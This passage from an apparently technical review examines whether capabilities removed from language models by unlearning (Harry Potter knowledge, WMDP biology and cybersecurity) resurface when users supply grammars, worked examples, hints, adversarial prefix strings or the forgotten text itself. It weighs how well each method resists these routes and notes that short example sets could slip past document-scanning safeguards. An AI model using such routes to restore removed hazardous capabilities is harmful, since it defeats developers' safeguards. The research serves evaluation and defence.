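### Harder sentences

Shaw and colleagues tested whether the Kalamang result holds for sentences that people actually need to translate. They chose Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little digital text. They gave GPT-4.1 a dictionary and either a 373-page grammar or only the 2,001 sentence pairs from it. One set of test sentences covered general topics, and the other covered health and humanitarian aid.

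The scores were far lower than for Kalamang. On the general sentences, the model scored 13.6 chrF with no material, 17.7 with the grammar and 19.2 with the sentence pairs. On the humanitarian sentences, the scores were 16.0, 23.4 and 24.3. Some translations were badly wrong. One English sentence was advice to keep away from anyone shouting in public. When a Kanuri speaker translated the model's version back into English, it was about a person who investigates where meetings take place.

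Human judges also compared the translations with those of native speakers, on a scale where 100% means the judges prefer both equally often. With the sentence pairs, the model's general translations scored 15% for fluency and 29% for accuracy. A linguist who worked from the grammar and dictionary scored 12% and 27%. The model's low scores may therefore be due as much to the materials as to the model.

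### What a user would have to supply

If these findings carry over to other subjects, a collection of worked examples is the material most likely to restore a removed capability. A book of theory alone would help less than its length suggests. A safeguard that looks for long technical documents in a prompt could miss the worked examples, which may be much shorter.

Current prompts can hold thousands of examples, and adding examples improved translation in the Kalamang experiments. When Aycock and colleagues added 400 sentence pairs to the plain list of about 1,200 from the book, Gemini's score rose from 26.6 to 33.4 for translation into Kalamang and from 33.1 to 38.5 for translation into English. Choosing relevant examples was more efficient. For each word in a test sentence, the researchers retrieved the five example sentences that matched it best. With these prompts, which averaged 800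 words, the model scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than with the whole book, and 33.4 into English, slightly lower than with the whole book.

A user can therefore get much of the benefit from a short prompt, and an ordinary search program can choose the examples, so the user doesn't need to understand them. But someone must first have collected the examples, and each new question may need different ones. This need for examples limits what a user can do in a field where few worked examples are public.

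Examples probably help more with learning to translate than with learning most other skills. The link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen a word usually cannot work out its meaning from a rule, but a single example can supply it. In mechanics, by contrast, one formula covers many cases that the examples don't include. Tests with other kinds of documents are needed to find out whether models can learn from stated rules.

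### Rules and procedures in supplied documents

In three of the four categories of CL-bench, a test of unfamiliar material, the document states the knowledge, rules or procedures that the model must apply. In the fourth, the model has to find a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. Dou and colleagues found that all ten models did worse in the fourth category, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.1, the best model overall at 23.7%, solved 18.1% of the tasks in that category. It solved more than 40% of the tasks on unfamiliar laws and regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems.

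This does not contradict the Kalamang result, because raw data are not the same as worked examples. It shows that models can use explicit rules, at least when the task is to find the right provision and apply it. The models still made many mistakes. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something relevant in the document, 62% misapplied something and 35% broke a formatting requirement; many failed in more than one way. Scores also fell as inputs grew longer, even though the average input was 10,400 tokens, a small fraction of a textbook.

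The low success rates partly reflect strict marking. Tasks average about 17 criteria, and an answer must meet all of them. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the criteria but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 of the 1,899 tasks by a single criterion, and counting those as successes would raise its completion rate to about 37%.

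In three-quarters of these near misses, the model overlooked a local requirement rather than a fact. For example, a document might require a report to include an exact warning label whenever a number is missing from a sequence. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the label fails the task. Whether such a slip would hinder a malicious user depends on the task, since the user can easily add a missing label to a report, but one omitted check can ruin a long procedure.

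Zhong and colleagues fixed some of these failures without changing the model. They had GPT-5.1 list the document's requirements, write an answer, check the answer against the list and correct it. This raised its success rate from 22.6% to 28.1%. None of twelve other methods, including several that search the document for relevant passages, raised it by as much as one point. A test with a single plain prompt can therefore underestimate what a determined user could get from the same model and document.

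Figures in technical sources are a further difficulty. *CLBench-V* tested six models on material that included charts, scientific figures and page images, and the best overall score was 0.28 out of 1. A removed subject whose literature depends on diagrams may be harder to restore than one that is mostly text.

### Written guidance for agents

Models do better when the supplied text is a practical guide to the kind of task they are given. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and editing files. The agents attempted 87 tasks, 81 of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. They attempted each one with and without "Skills", which are folders of written instructions that may also contain scripts, templates and worked examples. A Skill could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain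 the solution to the task.

Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The best combination used GPT-5.5 and improved from 51.5% to 67.3%. Success rose from 42.0% to 70.8% in natural science and from 29.5% to 48.4% in cybersecurity, but only from 45.7% to 55.4% in mathematics and operations research. The researchers think Skills help most where training covered the specialised procedures poorly. If so, the same guidance might help even more after a developer has removed a subject, as long as the model keeps the general abilities needed to follow the guidance.

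As with the Kalamang book, more text did not necessarily help. Performance improved by 19.0 points on tasks with compact Skills and 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length Skills, but by only 0.7 points on tasks with comprehensive documentation. Skills also lowered the success rate on 13 tasks. In some of these, the instructions prescribed a needlessly complicated procedure or led the agent away from a better approach of its own.

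The agents could not write adequate guidance for themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues had three of them write their own Skills and work from those alone. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no Skills. Some agents never found the files they had written, and the writing took effort away from the task, but the guidance was also sometimes confidently wrong. This is some reason to think that useful source material on a removed subject has to come from outside the model.

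These gains do not measure learning alone. The agents could already do a third of the tasks, and an agent can run a ready-made script without learning what it does. The experiment also lacked a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

It is also unclear how much guidance helps weaker models. In *SkillsBench*, MiniMax M2.7 with Skills slightly outperformed the stronger GLM 5.1 without them. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which has 842 test environments, reports that guidance mainly helps the strongest models and does not make up for weakness in others. It grades the steps an agent takes as well as the final result, which may explain part of the difference. The weakest model in *SkillsBench* gained only 4.1 points, which is consistent with the *SkillForgeBench* finding.

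### Learning by practice

Some skills require practice as well as instructions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests such a skill with an obscure board game that takes an experienced player two to four hours. The model plays ten times, keeps notes, and can consult the full rulebook at any time. Its final score is the better of its last two scores, each out of 21 objectives.

In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference to the scores or lowered them, so having the rulebook was not enough to play well. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it could play ten times instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI reports that leading models have scored above the median human on average since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, and have occasionally matched the best players.

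This combines learning from a text with learning from experience, so it does not show that the newest models read rulebooks better. Still, it shows how quickly results in this area go out of date, so the CL-bench scores above are a poor guide to what a current model can learn from a document.

### From a language to a removed subject

A translator has to combine many rules and facts to produce something that the source does not contain, and a reader of a technical manual often has to do the same. The Kalamang experiments show that a model can pick up a large body of unfamiliar material from one prompt and use it on new cases.

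But translation tests give credit for partly correct answers. Sentences with several errors can still be understandable and get a chrF score of 58, whereas a single error may make a technical procedure fail completely. Most test sentences are also short and independent, so a mistake in one does not affect the next. SkillsBench and CL-bench are better guides to long tasks, and both show that models leave out or misapply steps even when the instructions are in their context.

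Neither translation nor these newer tests measure hands-on knowledge. Someone learning a laboratory technique or a craft has to recognise when a step is going wrong and adjust to the equipment and materials. Authors often leave this knowledge out because it is hard to put into words, so a model often cannot learn it from source material in its prompt, although it may know something similar from another field.

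Prior knowledge also makes a language that is absent from the training data easier to learn than it might seem. A model that was never trained on Kalamang has still learned English, many other languages and what a verb or an object is, and has been trained extensively on translation. Aycock and colleagues could summarise Kalamang's grammar as a list of features only because Gemini had already learned what terms such as "word order" meant.

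A model that has lost one technique but kept the rest of its field is in much the same position as the models tested on Kalamang. A broader removal also takes out some of the underlying concepts, so the Kalamang scores are likely to overestimate how well source material can restore a whole subject.

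## Experiments that give an unlearned model hints

The models in the translation tests had almost no Kalamang to recall, but an approximately unlearned model may still have knowledge of the removed subject in its weights. Researchers test for resurfacing by giving the model a hint that doesn't contain the answer, such as a passage on the subject or a few solved questions.

### The model that forgot Harry Potter

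In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. To make it, Eldan and Russinovich further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, on Harry Potter text in which they had replaced names and other telling details with generic ones.

They measured the result with a score called Familiarity. The model receives the start of a passage, such as a sentence about Ron and Hermione practising spells, and continues it for 20 tokens. GPT-4 then looks for references in the continuation that were not in the prompt. It gives a grade of 3 for a name or detail unique to the books, 2 for something merely typical of them, such as wizards, and 1 or 0 for less. Only the top two grades count:

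Familiarity = (number of 3s + 0.2 × number of 2s) / number of continuations

A model with thirty 3s and twenty 2s in 100 continuations would score 0.34. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% lower than the original, so the original must have scored about 0.39.

Lynch and colleagues used the opening lines of the first book and one-paragraph and three-paragraph summaries of the series as hints. They tried to keep the answers out of the summaries. The hints raised the unlearned model's score and narrowed its gap to the original model, which received the same hints, but the original still scored higher every time.

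Some of this gain may come from the summaries themselves rather than from recall. They name Hogwarts, Voldemort and several other characters and places. If GPT-4 graded a continuation without seeing the summary, a model that copied "Voldemort" from the summary would score a full point. A summary that mentions wizards could also lead the model to write about wizards in general, which scores 0.2 each time.

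The researchers suspected that Familiarity scores overstated how well this unlearning method worked, because a high score requires the words that the method trains a model to avoid. So they had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions about the books. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original at choosing between two answers, and slightly better at writing short answers.

On the two-option questions, the model only has to reply "A" or "B", so it can show that it knows a name without writing it. That doesn't explain the short answers, which are often names. The difference there is probably because Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to continue passages differently, not to answer questions differently. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. On the easier questions, these classifiers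 picked out the right answer as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, and Familiarity had mostly measured whether the model would use it when continuing a story.

Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, repeated the hint test in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They compared three ways of removing knowledge of Harry Potter from the same Llama-2 model. The first was Eldan and Russinovich's method. The second, a contrastive version, also trained the model to do badly on the real text of the books. The third added latent adversarial training, in which an opposing procedure alters the model's internal activations to bring back the real text, and the model learns to avoid that text despite the alterations.

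| Model | Familiarity with summaries | Familiarity with text from the books |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive version | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive version with latent adversarial training | 0.039 | 0.028 |

Without hints, the original model scored 0.533 and the model unlearned by the first method scored 0.044. Summaries restored about 6% of what that method had removed (R = 0.027/0.489), and text from the books restored nothing. The book text raised the original model's score by 0.17, so the gap between the two models grew.

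Latent adversarial training cut the contrastive model's score with summaries by two-thirds and lowered its score on MMLU, the general exam, by 1.7 points. But the score with summaries was already low before this training. A model could reach 0.116 without naming anything from the books if 58% of its continuations contained generic wizardry. The trivia result is also a reason not to treat these low scores as proof of forgetting, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured Harry Potter knowledge only with Familiarity.

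### Solved examples from unrelated subjects

Multiple-choice tests don't require judging free text, but a model may not answer them at all. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) gave unlearned models five solved questions from subjects such as law, physics or mathematics, followed by a question on the removed subject. Law examples can't teach a model biology, so any gain must come from stored knowledge or from the examples showing what kind of reply the test requires.

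The experiments used two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU. LLMU trains a model to do worse at predicting the forget set while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction whenever it processes text from the forget set. The removed material was either biology as a whole, taken from Wikipedia, or the WMDP material on biology and cybersecurity.

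Doshi and Stickland report a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share it answered. After LLMU, Llama-3 got 11.7% of all the general biology questions right and 57.2% of those it answered, so it answered about 20% of the questions. With five chemistry examples, it answered about 62%.

The last column of the table below adjusts for unanswered questions by scoring each at 25%, the expected score from guessing. For Llama-3 after LLMU, without examples, the adjusted score is 11.7 + 0.25 × 79.5, or about 32%.

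| Model, method and test | Subject of the examples | All questions | Answered questions | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, LLMU, general biology | College chemistry | 11.7% → 39.6% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 32% → 49% |
| Llama-3, RMU, general biology | Jurisprudence | 13.6% → 37.6% | 34.2% → 42.4% | 29% → 40% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, general biology | High school physics | 7.4% → 25.9% | 47.2% → 53.5% | 28% → 39% |
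| Llama-3, RMU, WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 10.8% → 21.3% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 27% → 29% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 10.6% → 24.1% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 29% → 33% |

On general biology, 10 to 18 points of the gain remain after the adjustment. That is good evidence of stored knowledge, since the examples could not have supplied it. On the two WMDP tests, only 2 to 4 points remain. Doshi and Stickland tried about 40 variations of the prompt, including translations and rhymed versions of the questions, and report the best one for each model. Choosing the best of about 40 noisy scores could account for much of a gain that small.

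The way they selected models also made large percentage gains likely. In most cases they tuned the unlearning until a model scored below 20% without examples. A score that far below chance usually means the model often failed to give an answer, a problem that solved examples are well suited to fix. The largest increase in the paper, 1,750%, came from translating cybersecurity questions into Farsi, which raised one model's score from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below chance.

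### Five unlearning methods under one test

Diamant, Fetaya and Glazer (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, removed the need for this adjustment. They scored answers as Li and colleagues had, from the letter the model rated most probable, so no question went unanswered. They applied five methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B:

- RMU, described above
- ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which like RMU works on the model's internal representations
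- NPO (negative preference optimization), which adapts a technique for training models on human preferences so that it discourages the unwanted text
- SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO
- OrthoGrad, which tries to choose changes to the weights that don't interfere with the retain set

The solved examples came from three sources, all in the same field as the question. The most similar were other questions from the hazardous WMDP test, included to simulate a user who already knows part of the subject and wants the rest. "Boundary" questions were less similar; they are harmless but resemble the hazardous ones in subject and style. The least similar were high school and college exam questions. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

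| Model and method | No examples | WMDP examples | Boundary examples | School and college examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3, RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3, NPO | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
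| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 28.8% |

Only models unlearned with ELM regained accuracy. On Zephyr, school and college questions restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy (R = 0.74), boundary questions about half (0.52) and WMDP questions a third (0.33). On Llama-3, the best R was only 0.16. ELM's accuracy generally rose as the researchers added examples, then dipped slightly at the highest example counts.

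More relevant examples therefore helped less in both models. The original Zephyr scored within about 1.5 points whichever kind it received, so neither kind was better in general. The more relevant examples may have helped less because ELM suppresses answers when the prompt looks hazardous. WMDP examples would then keep the suppression active, while ordinary school biology would return the model to answering biology questions normally. Results on the boundary questions offer some support for this explanation. Zephyr after ELM scored 28% on them without examples, 77% with WMDP examples and 93% with other boundary questions as examples. Llama-3 after ELM scored 48%, 33% and 46% in the same conditions.

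The gains on the boundary questions call for some caution. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, four for each of 25 categories, so an example may give a clue to another question in its category. The questions also seem easy, since the original models got at least 98% of them right. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but nobody with the relevant expertise checked the biology ones.

The other four methods look robust in the table, but apparently only because the examples disabled the models. Llama-3 scored exactly 24.67% in five conditions, spread over two methods. On the boundary questions, both models scored exactly 25% after each of the four methods when the examples were other boundary questions. A model gets scores this uniform by choosing the same letter for nearly every question. The boundary questions are harmless, yet adding examples lowered Zephyr's score on them after SimNPO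 from 67% to 25%. Some unlearned models also break down when a prompt states the answer outright.

These results do not show that the knowledge is gone, because a model that has stopped responding to the question gives no evidence of what its weights still contain. In several cases the knowledge was still there. Diamant and colleagues also ran an attack that uses a model's weights to search for a string of text to put before the questions. The attack raised Llama-3's score on WMDP biology after OrthoGrad from 27.4% to 62.5%, close to the original model's 69.1%. A single string cannot hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of that gain must have come from knowledge still in the weights. Llama-3 after RMU reached only 28.1% under the same attack, but RMU had also lowered its MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%.

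The Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts that a few examples bring back a suppressed capability, but they did so for only one method in five. The prediction assumes that the model processes the examples normally. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations, so the model may not treat examples about the removed subject as evidence.

Diamant and colleagues found that solved examples produced no comparable recovery in cybersecurity. There was also less to recover, because the original models scored only 44.4% and 41.8% on those questions and unlearning had lowered those scores by 8 to 18 points.

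The same study placed passages of varying length before the questions, taken from the forget set, the retain set or general Wikipedia articles. However, its main-text conclusions about context are based on the solved examples, so the evidence that relevance doesn't help applies to examples, not to passages. Results from forget-set passages would also be harder to interpret. These passages are the best reminders because they are closest to what the model lost, but they may also contain the answers to the questions.

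### Separating stored knowledge from other gains

Accuracy may rise after a hint for at least three reasons: the model may recall something it still stores, learn how to answer, or find clues in the prompt. Each experiment above rules out some of these explanations but not all.

If the examples in a prompt are unrelated to the removed topic, a model's recovery cannot come from clues in them. A tester can also rule out the effect of the answer format by forcing the model to choose among the letters, as Diamant and colleagues did, and then checking how often it picks each one. Reordering the options shows whether the model always answers "C". In the sample prompt Diamant and colleagues published, the examples are answered in words and only the final question has lettered options. If all their prompts had this form, Zephyr's recovery after unlearning with ELM cannot come from seeing letters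 used as answers.

Another source of error is that a model can score 46% on WMDP biology by always picking the longest option. Zephyr's 55.8% after ELM is clearly above that level, so at least part of the recovery must have another source, but its 39.7% with WMDP examples is below it. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter question set, which leaves out questions with such giveaways, could show how much this habit contributes to the scores.

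Clues are harder to exclude when the hint is about the removed subject. Diamant and colleagues abandoned a fourth attack, in which a second model writes a text to precede each question, because the texts often pointed to the right answer. A stricter approach is to withhold one item from everything the model receives and then ask for it. Hu, Fu and colleagues did this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), using further training instead of a prompt. They left every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the training text, and the model still recovered her name.

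The most informative control is a model that never saw the material. It should have the same size and general training as the unlearned model, and it should receive the same hints. Subtracting its gain removes whatever comes from format and clues:

recall = (unlearned model's gain from the hint) − (control model's gain from the hint)

Suppose a hint raises the unlearned model's score from 28% to 50% and the control's from 27% to 38%. The gains are 22 and 11 points, so about half of the unlearned model's recovery is resurfacing. If the control had also gained 22 points, both models would have learned the same thing from the hint, and the result would not be evidence of incomplete removal.

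None of the experiments in this section included a model that had never been trained on the removed subject. They compared the unlearned model with the original. That comparison is useful, but the original already knows the subject and the format, so a hint can add little. Zephyr gained nothing from school biology questions before unlearning, but this doesn't show how much they would help a version that had never been trained on biological threats.

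Subtracting the control's gain can understate what an unlearned model recalls. Unlearning sometimes makes a model worse at using its prompt, as the collapse to a single letter suggests, and such a model gains less from format and clues than the control does. A positive difference is therefore good evidence of stored knowledge, but a model may also show no difference just because it can no longer use the hint.

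Researchers leave the control out mainly because of its cost, since it usually means training a model from scratch on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues did train such models for biology, and tested them with 16 solved examples. It is cheaper to remove invented information, such as the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, because the model from before it was trained on them can serve as the control.

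## Experiments that give an unlearned model the forgotten text

Open-book tests put the answer itself in the prompt, rather than a hint, and check whether an unlearned model can read it there. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (first posted in October 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026), Peng, Afshar and colleagues found that many unlearned models fail even when the prompt states the answer. The test should be easy if, as Shumailov and colleagues argue, a useful model can work from any text it receives.

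### The same questions with and without the answer

The experiments use TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Peng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2B-IT, which has about two billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion, on these pairs. They then used six unlearning methods to make each model forget ten of the authors (5%), who are covered by 200 of the questions.

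In the open-book test, the prompt tells the model to answer from a supplied context, which is the correct answer copied from the forget set. For example, the model is asked where the author Hina Ameen grew up, and the context says she grew up in Karachi. The paper calls the ability to use such a context "contextual utility".

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each answer 1 if it matched the correct one in substance and 0 if it did not. A human marker gave the same score for 97.5% of a sample of 120 answers. The researchers also measured general utility, a combined score on material outside the forget set.

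Gemma's open-book score was 15.5% to 100% lower after unlearning than before. On Qwen3-8B, the score fell by 13.4% to 100% with every method except UNDIAL, which did little harm. The table shows the average marks on Gemma for five of the six methods.

| Method | Without the answer in the prompt | With the answer in the prompt | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
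| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The sixth method, gradient ascent, also brought the open-book score close to zero, but it wrecked the model's general utility. More surprisingly, RMU's recovery ratio R is 0, because putting the answer in the prompt made no difference. By the usual standards RMU is the best method in the table, since the model forgot everything and kept the highest general utility. On Qwen3-8B with the answer in the prompt, RMU scored 0.05, NPO 0.84 and UNDIAL 0.97.

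The methods that remove the most knowledge also tend to leave the model least able to use an answer given in the prompt. A model unlearned with UNDIAL does well on the open-book test, but it still answers nearly 40% of the closed-book questions correctly, which is more than a model trained without the forgotten authors does.

The wrong answers differed by unlearning method. After RMU, Gemma repeated meaningless syllables. After DPO, it answered one question with only the word "patrie". After NPO, it wrote fluent but false statements, such as that Hina Ameen grew up in Tokyo. After UNDIAL, it still mentioned Karachi but added that her mother was an environmental scientist, which was not in the context.

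### How the methods work

A model normally learns an answer by reducing its loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to that answer. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit. It is 0.69 when p is 50%, 6.9 when p is 0.1%, and keeps growing as p approaches zero. Training therefore keeps raising the loss after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this damages the model's internal representations of the words involved. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, which protects some of the model's general utility but did not preserve its open-book score.

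NPO compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, use a form of its loss that is equivalent to

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_original)^β),

where β is a setting the developer chooses. The loss falls as the new model gives the answer a lower probability than the original did. The push also weakens along the way. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become a million times less probable receives about 40% of the initial push. This explains why a model can still write fluently after NPO. But the training lowers the probability of the correct answer itself, and that reluctance can persist when the answer appears in the prompt.

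DPO trains the model on pairs of replies to the same question, teaching it to give a refusal or a made-up answer instead of the true one.

RMU, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, changes the model's hidden activations directly. Its loss has two parts:

loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h_original(retain text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part moves the activations for forget-set text towards the same random point, and the second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

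*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with a person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU moves all the text about both parents to one point, the later layers receive the same input for each parent and cannot distinguish them. The same thing happens when a user pastes the sentence about the florist into the prompt, because that sentence is also forget-set text and the model scrambles it before the later layers can use it.

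UNDIAL takes the model's own predictions on the forget set, lowers the scores of the remembered words, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. This gives training a fixed target, so it doesn't have to keep making the answer less likely. Peng and colleagues think this is why UNDIAL does less harm to the model's ability to read text in its prompt. They base these explanations on the form of the loss functions and leave a fuller theoretical analysis to later work.

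### How the penalty spreads

Most unlearning objectives contain one term for the forget set and another for the retain set. Neither term specifies how the model should respond when a prompt mentions the forgotten subject in a question about something else, so the forget term's penalty can affect any prompt containing the same words.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, tested models that had unlearned the WMDP material by placing a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the MMLU answer. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on the MMLU questions alone and 29.4%, not far above guessing, when a WMDP question came first. Inserting a little forget-related content into the MMLU question lowered the score only to 51.5%.

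In one example, the researchers asked a model unlearned with RMU which pigment makes plants green, a question unrelated to the removed knowledge. The model correctly answered "chlorophyll". When they added a preface about a biosafety review, it replied "This is a saaaa".

Ling and colleagues attribute the problem to where unlearning moves the activations. Their method, RA², moves them towards nearby activations that the model uses for retained text, so that later layers can still process them. The resulting model scored 56.6% on the harmless exam questions alone and 43.0% when they followed a hazardous question. That is much better than RMU, but still a drop of 13.6 points.

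### An objective that allows reading

Peng and colleagues wanted models to forget a fact and still use it when a prompt supplied it. They added a third term to the usual objective:

J = −λ_f × L_f + λ_r × L_r + λ_c × C

Training minimizes J. L_f is the model's loss on the forget set, and it has a minus sign, so training raises it. L_r is the loss on the retain set, which training lowers. The new context term, C, measures how much the model's predictions differ from the original model's when the prompt contains both a forgotten question and its answer. The three λ values set the weight of each term.

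C is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL = Σ p_new(word) × log(p_new(word) / p_original(word))

The sum covers every possible next word. Suppose that, given the context, the original model assigns "Karachi" a probability of 90% and "Tokyo" 10%, while the unlearned model assigns them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. It falls to zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The term therefore trains the unlearned model to use the context as well as the original did, but not better.

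The researchers added this term to RMU, NPO and UNDIAL. The average open-book score for the three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Most of the improvement came from RMU, whose score rose from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma and from 0.05 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. The average for the other two methods rose from about 0.82 to 0.98 on Gemma and from about 0.91 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B.

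Forgetting changed little. The closed-book score rose by about 2 percentage points on Gemma and 3 on Qwen3-8B, and general utility stayed almost the same. But NPO's closed-book score rose by 6 points on both models, from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen3-8B. This was the largest rise allowed, because the researchers had chosen the weight of the context term from settings that kept closed-book scores within 6 points of the standard method's.

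After unlearning with RMU and the context term, Gemma scored 0.01 without the answer in its prompt and 0.99 with it. A model can therefore forget information thoroughly and still use it when it appears in the prompt. The failure to use it comes from particular training objectives, and a developer can avoid it.

### Larger forget sets and harder contexts

The context term trains the model on forgotten questions paired with their correct answers, and the main open-book test uses pairs of the same kind. A score near 1 could partly come from training on similar prompts, so tests with different contexts are more informative.

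Peng and colleagues tested Gemma when it had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. At every size, all three standard methods weakened its use of supplied answers, RMU reduced the score to zero, and adding the context term restored the score to near the ideal level. Results were similar on PISTOL, a set of invented sales contracts in which the same companies appear repeatedly. With the answer supplied, standard RMU scored 0.25 or 0.00, depending on which contracts the model had to forget, and the context term raised these scores to 1.00 and 0.80.

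The researchers then altered the context. For one test, a language model turned each answer into a longer paragraph, which could contain irrelevant or invented details. One paragraph describes Hina Ameen's studies of sediments and minerals without saying outright that she writes about geology. In other tests, the researchers placed false answers beside the true one. The table gives Gemma's scores before and after they added the context term.

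| Context in the prompt | NPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Long, noisy paragraph | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| Answer and one false answer | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.85 |
| Answer and five false answers | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.01 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.82 |

The context term helped in every case, so the model learned something more general than the practice prompts. But RMU's recovery was much weaker when the wording changed. Some of the remaining errors may not be caused by unlearning, because a two-billion-weight model could struggle with noisy or contradictory text anyway. The original model's scores on the same contexts would show whether this is true, but the comparison covers only the unlearned versions.

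Standard RMU stayed close to zero throughout. The researchers also tested one question with a paraphrased context and with a context that required simple reasoning. Standard RMU produced nonsense both times, while the version with the context term answered correctly.

### Opposite aims for private and dangerous material

Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless material that a developer has to remove for legal or policy reasons, such as a copyrighted chapter or a user's own records. For example, a man might ask a company to erase his income from its model, then later paste in his payslip and ask for help with his taxes. He wants the model to use the payslip, so a nonsense answer would be no help to him, even though his income had been erased from the model.

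When the subject is dangerous, the developer fears this same ability. Adding the context term would train the model to help with a technical paper that a user pastes in. Standard RMU was the worst method for the man with the payslip, but it looks like the best one for safety.

The definition of exact unlearning fits the goal of privacy, since a model retrained without the forgotten text could still read it in a prompt. A developer who removes private records and hazardous texts from the same model would need a different objective for each.

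### Protection or damage

A developer could try to rely on this failure as a safeguard. In support of this, RMU almost completely blocked the use of supplied answers in two models, at three sizes of forget set, and with contexts that did not repeat the forgotten wording. Repeating a stated answer is also about the easiest way to use a text, so a model that cannot do it is unlikely to learn a complicated procedure from the same kind of material.

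The outputs, however, look more like damage than like a working safeguard. A safeguard should clearly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. The chlorophyll example and the fall from 56.4% to 29.4% on exam questions both show failures to answer harmless requests. A doctor or safety officer who pastes in an article on a removed subject could get nonsense in reply to a harmless question. General utility tests would not reveal this problem because they leave out prompts that mention the forgotten material.

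The failure also doesn't occur consistently. Chen and colleagues tested models that had unlearned facts about famous people, with and without access to web search, Wikipedia and a local database of summaries. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer it reproduced. The original Qwen3-8B scored 58.2 without tools and 86.7 with them. After NPO, the model scored 28.3 without tools and 86.0 with them, within a point of the original's score with tools. This gives an R of 1.93.

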